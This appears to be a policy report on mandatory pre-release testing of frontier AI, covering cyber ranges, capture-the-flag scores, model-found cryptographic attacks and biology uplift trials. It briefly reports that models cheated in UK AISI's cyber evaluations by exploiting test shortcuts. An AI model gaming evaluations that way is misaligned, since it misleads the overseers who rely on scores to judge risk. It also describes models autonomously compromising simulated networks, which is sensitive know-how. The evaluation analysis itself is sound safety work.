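The weakest part of the case for disclosure is timing. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its risk assessment by the time it deploys a model, but nobody has to check the assessment first. Incident reports and lawsuits come even later. That may be soon enough when the model runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did, but not once the developer has published the model's parameters or a thief has copied them.

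Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest harms. Suppose a release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But a developer worth $20 billion can't lose more than that in court, so its expected loss is only $20 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would benefit the public but cost the company more than it saved. If the damage came from an attack, the victims would also have to prove which model the attacker used, which is hard if he ran a downloaded copy on his own machines.

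Opponents of mandatory testing can reply that the government already has ways to deal with urgent cases. Commerce stopped Fable 5 within hours. Leading developers give CAISI early access to models, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview though no law required it. These protections are real, but companies can withdraw their cooperation, and the legal powers may not survive a court challenge. The protections are weakest for open-weight models, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available and the voluntary federal framework excludes open models. This reply is also hard to reconcile with the fear of arbitrary power, because it relies on the kind of discretion that officials used against Fable 5.

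Opponents have a better argument about open models, which is that an American testing law could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model but could do little about a foreign one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that anyone can already download countless open models, many of them developed overseas. The law would still be worth having if American open models were ahead of foreign ones, because it would give defenders some time, but it would give them very little if American models were behind.

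### What would change opponents' minds

Thierer's principle makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats, and Ball thinks governments should respond to events, so evidence should be able to persuade both of them. The most persuasive evidence would be a serious attack using a released model whose dangerous ability a standard test would have revealed beforehand. The Hugging Face break-in does not qualify, although it has made politicians and OpenAI more willing to accept stricter rules. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's first AI safety bill, objects to waiting for such proof: "In national security, you don't wait for an attack". His objection is strongest for biological weapons and open-weight models, where the attack that provided the proof might do irreversible harm.

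Opponents of mandatory testing could no longer argue that the tests are unreliable if separate teams testing the same model reached the same result, and if high scores reliably predicted what attackers could do with it. Researchers could test those predictions by comparing CAISI's findings with what users later managed to do with the same models. If the tests had missed most of the dangerous abilities, or had repeatedly flagged harmless models, supporters of a mandate would have to reconsider. The comparison would require CAISI to share its results, which it may no longer be free to do.

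## Can cyber tests show when a model needs review?

Doubts about the tests, which underlie much of the case against mandatory testing, are weakest for hacking. This is because testers can let a model carry out a whole attack on a practice network and check by computer whether it worked, while no biology test can safely include a whole attack.

### From exam questions to whole networks

The easiest cyber tests to run are sets of questions about computer security. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much use to a skilled attacker. A high score may only reflect textbook knowledge, so it is a reason to run harder tests and not much more.

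In capture-the-flag tasks, the model must exploit a weakness in a small test system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Software scores the attempt by checking the text. These tasks are good for comparing models because every model gets the same ones. But the task designers planted each weakness, so the model starts with the information that one exists, and each task tests one skill in isolation.

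Finding unknown flaws in real software is a stronger sign, because the model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had published. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company's researchers pointed it at. Such tests are hard to repeat, though, because once developers fix a flaw, the next model is tested on a different program, and officials can't easily compare the two results.

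Many flaws are also harmless in practice, for instance because an attacker can't reach the faulty code. Testers can show that a flaw is not harmless by running a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get round a system's protections.

The tests closest to a real attack use a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must complete a long chain of steps. It has to plan, keep track of what it has found and recover from mistakes. Ranges are the best of these tests for setting an alert threshold because testers can give partial credit for each step.

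### Results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Before April 2025, no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The institute also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Testers told the model to attack and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

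UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the same range in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, and also completed the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary computer network leading to the industrial systems that Cooling Tower focuses on.

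Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. If a model finishes 3 times in 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If it finishes 6 times, the interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. So the results on The Last Ones don't establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. A trigger for review doesn't need that comparison, because one genuine success shows that a model can complete the attack, and a criminal can also make repeated attempts.

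Testers have to read the record of each attempt as well as the result, because a model can succeed through a shortcut that exists only in the test, and its score then overstates what it could do elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

A law that required testing only when a developer announced a new model could miss improvements like the one in Mythos Preview, whose newer version kept the old name. UK AISI notes that its view of the frontier can change with later versions of the same model.

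The ranges are easier targets than a well-run company network. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders and isn't penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems by itself. That justifies a review, because many organisations have such systems, but it doesn't show how the model would do against a bank. The difficulty of attacking real networks is little reassurance, since OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. UK AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

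### How fast the scores rise

UK AISI tracks the trend by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete in a suite of narrow hacking exercises. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes.

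In November 2025, the institute estimated that the longest time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by almost three and the second by almost six. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. When the institute published these results, it couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

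Independent estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus, working with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. UK AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time for general software tasks is 4.2 months.

These figures are least reliable for the most capable models, where a trigger matters most. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, even though the institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

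The cap keeps results comparable from year to year, but those results understate what an attacker with more money could do. So officials would need capped tests to follow the trend and tests with a generous budget to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Scores can also jump past an alert threshold between two tests. On one of OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If OpenAI had set an alert threshold at 50 per cent and a capability threshold at 75, the later model would have crossed both at once. The company decided to plan as though each new model could reach its "High" level, which is sensible when scores rise this fast.

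### What four developers count as dangerous

Companies describe dangerous hacking ability in similar terms but differ in how closely they tie it to a test. Meta's thresholds in the table come from the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The other definitions are those METR had collected by December 2025.

| Developer and level | Ability that counts | Test tied to it |
|---|---|---|
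| OpenAI, High | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks | No test or pass mark in the definition |
| OpenAI, Critical | Building working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction | No test or pass mark in the definition |
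| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale | No test or pass mark in the definition |
| Anthropic, no formal threshold | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks; Anthropic listed this as needing investigation | "Specialized evaluations", with no pass mark |
| Meta, High | Contributing substantially to a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Capture-the-flag screen, then attacks on a defended network or real software |

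Meta's rule comes closest to one an official could apply. Meta screens models with simple capture-the-flag tasks and measures pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the score reaches 75 per cent in any task category, Meta provisionally rates the model as high risk and will not deploy it as planned until it has completed harder tests.

This screen is more sensitive than it looks. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

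1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

That reaches 75 per cent when *p* is about 0.13, so a model that fails 87 per cent of its attempts can still go forward to the harder tests. A screen should err towards sending too many models forward rather than too few.

At the next stage, Meta gives two examples of results that would confirm the high rating. The model might complete an attack on a corporate-scale network at least once in ten attempts without setting off standard defences, or demonstrate a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

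Mythos Preview's three successes on The Last Ones would meet the number the first example requires, but the range couldn't test whether the model would have set off any defences. The model's record with real software might well have met the second example's requirement. Two competent testers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model if they ran different tests.

OpenAI's definitions leave more to judgment. For example, in August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

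OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model rated Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, monitored the model whenever it worked as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. The company estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

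A regulator could usefully copy the "cannot rule out" standard. OpenAI acted on preliminary results instead of letting Astra run under weaker security while the company looked for proof. But because the standard had no pass mark, another company with the same results could have kept running its model under weaker security, and outsiders would have had trouble showing that it had broken its own rule.

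### The cryptography findings

Most hacking exploits programmers' mistakes. But cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, can be weaker than experts believed, and then even a program without mistakes that uses it is vulnerable.

HAWK is an experimental digital signature system meant to prove that information is authentic even if attackers have quantum computers. Researchers at Leiden University helped design it, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview then found a much better attack, working with an Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly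 $100,000.

For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no working system was at risk.

Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack works on 7 of the 10 rounds in the version tested. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but still far too slow to use.

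In early runs of the AES work, the model did not attempt the problem because it treated an improvement as impossible. It succeeded only after researchers told it several times to look for something new. Testers who stopped after the early runs would have recorded no ability.

Verification can also be slow. The researchers could confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but two of them needed nearly a month to become confident of an AES result that the model had found in a week. A government with 30 days to examine a model could spend all of them checking one proof. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) judged the HAWK and AES findings "very different in quality".

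On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses, found by AI, in the cryptography of some current systems. The agencies said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both had promptly told the government and were withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

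### Would a cyber threshold have given warning?

The attack on HAWK would probably not have crossed any of the thresholds in the table. HAWK was not protecting any system in use, so its weakness was neither useful in real attacks, as OpenAI's High level requires, nor a critical flaw in popular software, as in Meta's example. The broad wording of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds could, however, cover the December weaknesses. But that wording could be used to classify a weakness only after somebody had found it.

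The existing tests would not have pointed to cryptography in advance. Capture-the-flag contests often include cryptographic puzzles, but these usually contain a deliberate mistake for the player to find. UK AISI's time-horizon tasks test skills such as taking programs apart and attacking websites, while its ranges test whether a model can work its way through a network. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers cryptography.

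High scores on the ordinary tests could still have put the right models under review. Mythos Preview and Astra both attracted attention for their general hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed which models found the December weaknesses or exactly when, so outsiders cannot check whether those models had already crossed a cyber threshold.

Mathematical ability would have been a better indicator. By July, models were solving open research problems, and Anthropic argued that the same skills applied to cryptography. Anthropic had also worked with researchers from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin to build CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests based on many ciphers. Testers can use weakened ciphers to measure partial progress, such as when a model advances from attacking six rounds of AES to seven. An alert threshold could be based on that progress.

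Cyber tests would not catch everything. The attack on HAWK depended on finding one hidden symmetry in the mathematics. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack if somebody could find it efficiently. A model searching for it might find nothing one day and a much better attack the next.

The December discoveries support testing before release, since Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses by testing for them. But testing is also risky, because a successful test gives the testers a method of attack. Both companies restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A testing law would need to require similar precautions of every evaluator, including government evaluators.

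### The same skill attacks and defends

Someone who finds a software flaw can exploit it or repair it, so a high score on a cyber test doesn't show whether a model will help attackers or defenders more. Critics can fairly ask why such a score should count against the model at all. Meta acknowledges that offensive and defensive uses are hard to separate cleanly.

Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), noticed that Mythos Preview did better on UK AISI's cyber range the more tokens it used. He concluded that if this continues, defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will.

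But spending is only part of it, because the result also depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and one search with a model has an 80 per cent chance of finding each. Defenders search first and repair eight. If the attackers' search is independent, their chance of finding at least one of the remaining two is

1 − 0.2^2 = 0.96, or 96 per cent.

Attackers will probably find nothing if their search tends to turn up the same flaws that defenders have already found and fixed. They may succeed if it turns up different flaws, but the model's test score is the same in both cases. The outcome also depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws, and Anthropic reports that people already struggle to check and fix all the bugs that models discover.

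Supporters of a cyber trigger can accept all this, because the score only has to start a review. Reviewers can then arrange for defenders to get the model before others, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. When a model reaches Meta's threshold, the company promises to study how much the ability would help attackers and defenders, and to consider early access for major software providers, widely used open-source projects and security services. An August letter backed by OpenAI and Anthropic urged organisations to use this "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

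The reply is convincing if the window leaves enough time for the repairs. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In a later joint test with CAISI, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models.

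A few months may be enough to repair an important program, but replacing cryptography takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the December weaknesses than almost anyone, expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. They had expected the move to take several years, and many organisations have fewer engineers to do the work.

With an open-weight model, staged access ends as soon as the developer publishes the parameters.

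### Checking scores against real attacks

Officials could check cyber scores as already suggested for CAISI's findings, by comparing them with what people later do with the same models. They would need to write down before release what they expect attackers to achieve, then compare those predictions with investigations of real attacks a year later.

Comparing test scores with actual attacks would be misleading for the most closely guarded models. Developers restrict the models that score highest, so a year without attacks might mean the restrictions worked, not that the tests overestimated the danger. Open-weight models would provide better evidence because anyone can use them without those restrictions. Even then, investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

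Authorised attacks on real networks would avoid both difficulties. A company could invite testers to attack its systems with a model under supervision, with its usual defenders on duty, and compare the outcome with the model's score on a cyber range. UK AISI plans to track how AI-assisted searches for flaws and authorised break-ins perform on real systems.

To learn who gains, researchers would also have to track repairs. They could measure what share of the serious flaws that defenders found with early access had fixes that users installed before an equally capable model became public. If most did, giving defenders early access would be a good response to a high test score. If most did not, reviewers would have reason to hold such models back for longer.

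## Can biology tests show when a model needs review?

No biology test can safely include a whole attack, so testers use harmless materials to test parts of the work and estimate the rest. These estimates are so uncertain that developers have had to make decisions about models whose danger they could neither show nor rule out.

### Why companies state the threshold as uplift

A model could help a novice who wants to cause an outbreak but lacks the training, or a trained biologist who is stuck on a problem that only a few specialists can solve. There are far more novices, but the biologist needs much less help. Trained users are already a practical concern. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological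 weapons*.

A test score doesn't show how much a model helps the person using it. A model might answer 90 per cent of the questions in a virology exam, but if all the answers are in textbooks, a novice with a search engine could have found them. A model that scores 60 per cent could be more dangerous if it correctly answers the questions that novices usually get wrong. Companies therefore state their biological thresholds as uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. Meta's framework excludes any catastrophe that people could already cause without general-purpose AI.

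Uplift is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word doesn't specify what a study measures. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed at a task with internet search, 8 per cent with last year's model and 10 per cent with the new one. The new model doubles the success rate compared with search but raises it by only a quarter compared with last year's model. A rule that always used last year's model as the baseline might never trigger a review, even if success rose every year. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

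### Written tests

Written questions are the quickest evidence to collect, because software can mark a model's answers within hours. General biology exams mostly test facts, which a novice can look up. The Virology Capabilities Test is harder and asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image.

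In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post on lessons from a later laboratory trial. The experts averaged about 22 per cent in the test's original results. The model scored about 44 per cent, so it still got more than half the questions wrong. An expert might notice a bad answer, but a novice probably wouldn't.

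Newer tests are meant to be closer to daily laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than what scientists see at the bench. In another OpenAI test, a model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that this test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have memorised these results, but 21 is too few to distinguish similar models.

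A low score on a biology test is more informative than a high one, as with questions about computer security. A model that can explain why an experiment failed might help the person running it, but only if that person can describe the problem and carry out the advice.

### Planning and computer tasks with human participants

In the next most expensive studies, people use a model to write a plan or solve problems on a computer. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version without the usual refusals. Biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND, a policy research organisation, also found no significant difference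 that year in a study of attack planning, but its participants had to use public models, which often refused to help.

Later models have done better. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Among 33 biologists with doctorates, those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

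*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

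These studies show that models now help people a great deal with the desk work, but not whether anyone could carry out the plan.

### The Active Site trial

The best laboratory evidence comes from Active Site, a research organisation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were brief or had no more than ten participants.

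The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitated the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without them (6.6 per cent). The model group did better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organisers tracked. Using combined data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times,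 where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

The two percentages are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish.

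A rough calculation shows how big the trial should have been. If 6.6 per cent succeed without a model and the true rate with one is twice that, or 13.2 per cent, a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference (using a one-sided 5 per cent test) needs about

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 350 people per group.

Active Site had fewer than a quarter of that number. Nobody seems to have published a larger trial since, or one with newer models. There also seems to be no published controlled trial of how much models help trained biologists in the laboratory.

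### Why good answers led to so few finished experiments

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. The trial gives this some support. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a careful hand movement. Hong and colleagues add that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

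But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right materials, and 12 of them finished the task. Of the 44 failures, 27 began at the computer, although all 44 had looked like failures at the bench. Many people had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 of the 56 made a choice that could have worked.

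Of the 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. That rate may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who choose materials carefully may also handle them carefully. Still, 41 per cent is much less reassuring than the original count's 21 per cent (12 ÷ 56).

This matters for late 2026 because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. Seven SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills.

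Evidence also suggests that laboratory work remains an obstacle. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less with laboratory experiments, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The mid-2025 trial probably understates how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice, but nobody has measured by how much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

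### What developers did without proof

Two developers had to decide before any of these laboratory results existed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and better security against theft. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

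OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated it as "High" capability in biology and added safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August 2026. The bioweapon filters had been missing from some contractors' exchanges with its models for 11 months. An outside reviewer who checked only the models' capabilities would not have found this gap.

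The companies' thresholds remain broad. The table lists the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, and in the second version of Meta's framework. Its entries for OpenAI use the wording of OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| Developer and level | Whom the model would help | Ability that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and then using, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
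| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replacing the world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise need, for a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 |
| Meta, known medium-impact weapons | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough scientific help to complete complex work, or to make a weak attack more harmful |
| Meta, known high-impact weapons | Skilled, well-resourced groups | Help in producing such a weapon at scale, or in making a weaker one equally harmful |
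| Meta, novel weapons | Skilled groups with extensive resources | Meaningfully faster development of a weapon with significant new capabilities |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people |

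None of these definitions includes a pass mark. Anthropic's policy says the company can't yet specify in great detail, ahead of time, which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A regulator that copied the wording would still have to decide what evidence to accept as proof of a crossing.

Most of the uncertainty is now about novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as able to help with known weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones (Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5). In September it reached the same conclusion about Claude Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and gave that model the same biological safeguards as its predecessor (Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1).

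The wording of the threshold affects such judgments. Anthropic (2026) revised its definition for novel weapons in May to "better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi objects that the new definition covers only models that can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways a model might help. For example, a model might let a team's existing experts work three times as fast. A legal trigger should cover that model too, since it would make the team more dangerous.

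### Proven uplift, or failure to rule it out

A law could require outside review if a trial shows that a model gives dangerous uplift, or if the developer can't rule this out.

The argument for requiring proof of uplift is that fears have so far exceeded the evidence. Before Active Site announced its results, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the model group and 12 per cent of the internet group would finish the core tasks. In fact, 5.2 and 6.6 per cent did. A rule that requires review whenever experts can't exclude uplift would depend on the judgment of similar people. Nobody can prove that a model provides no uplift at all, so a cautious official could keep any model under review indefinitely.

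False alarms have costs as well. A developer that wrongly rates a model as dangerous may add filters that also block vaccine researchers.

But the faster AI develops, the riskier it is to wait for proof. The Active Site trial began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released while participants were still working in the lab. A rule that required proof would usually get it after the model had been on sale for months. It would also have flagged no model so far, even one that did help, because the only large trial was too small to detect even a doubling.

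Requiring proof of the danger would also reward developers for running few trials, while requiring them to rule it out would give them a reason to run good ones.

How much doubt should be enough depends on what the trigger starts. Suppose that a model with a dangerous ability would do an expected $5 billion of damage if its developer released it as planned, and that either a review or a ban would prevent this. If a review costs $10 million, including the delay, it is worth doing when the chance that the model has the ability exceeds

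$10 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

If a ban costs $2 billion in lost benefits, it is worthwhile only when the chance exceeds 40 per cent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why failure to rule out an ability can justify examining a model without justifying a ban.

Experience suggests that outside review can be fairly quick. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, before the public release on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. It also found that an early version, tested with its outer filters off, rarely refused test requests for help evading checks on suspicious orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. The full set of safeguards planned for release had blocked the requests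 throughout, so the model's own refusals were a backup.

The "cannot rule out" rule may soon fail to distinguish between models. Written tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models, and the only large laboratory trial was inconclusive. If the legal standard is whether a model might help a novice with a known weapon, almost every new frontier model now meets it, so for biology the rule amounts to testing every frontier model.

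Officials could accept this and focus those reviews on safeguards, where SecureBio found something to fix. They could reserve the longer, more expensive capability studies for models that might help with novel weapons. The news site gentic.news argues for warning levels between the two Anthropic thresholds, because a developer that lacks a conclusive test will tend to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the line. An intermediate level that warns of the more serious danger might be that a model helps trained biologists solve some, but not all, of the problems that would otherwise require a leading specialist.

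### Specialised biological models

Some biological risk comes from specialised models that no general-purpose trigger would cover. Scientists train these models on biological data to predict protein structures or design new molecules. The models can't guide a novice through an experiment, and many can't answer written exam questions. Their main users are trained people, so a trial with novices would reveal little about their risk.

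They also need much less computation than a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That is a hundredth of the EU's current threshold and a thousandth of the one in the American state laws. The state laws set no separate threshold for biological models, and their revenue tests for large developers would usually exempt a university laboratory anyway.

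A lower compute threshold would catch many harmless tools along with the few worrying ones. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) instead proposes "if-then" rules that name hazardous capabilities and pair each with a response officials prepare in advance. This avoids burdening every protein model, but someone has to test the tools, and their makers are often academics with no safety staff.

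Developers of some biological AI tools withhold details to limit misuse, but general-purpose models may make this less effective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio have built a test of whether coding agents can recreate such a tool from the limited information its makers publish. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) predicts that agents will get better at this as their research and programming skills improve. If they can do it reliably, programming ability becomes an indicator of biological risk, and keeping the original tool private offers much less protection.

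General models can also operate specialised tools for people who don't know how to use them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that a model combined with such tools can produce help that the model alone would refuse to give. Evaluators who test a frontier model without these tools may therefore clear a combination that nobody has examined.

### What would settle the matter

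The most useful study would repeat the Active Site trial with the models of late 2026 and about 350 people in each group. It should also include people with some university training in biology, who may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Some participants should have specialised tools as well as a general model. The organisers would have to announce beforehand how much uplift would count as dangerous, so nobody could choose the figure after seeing the results.

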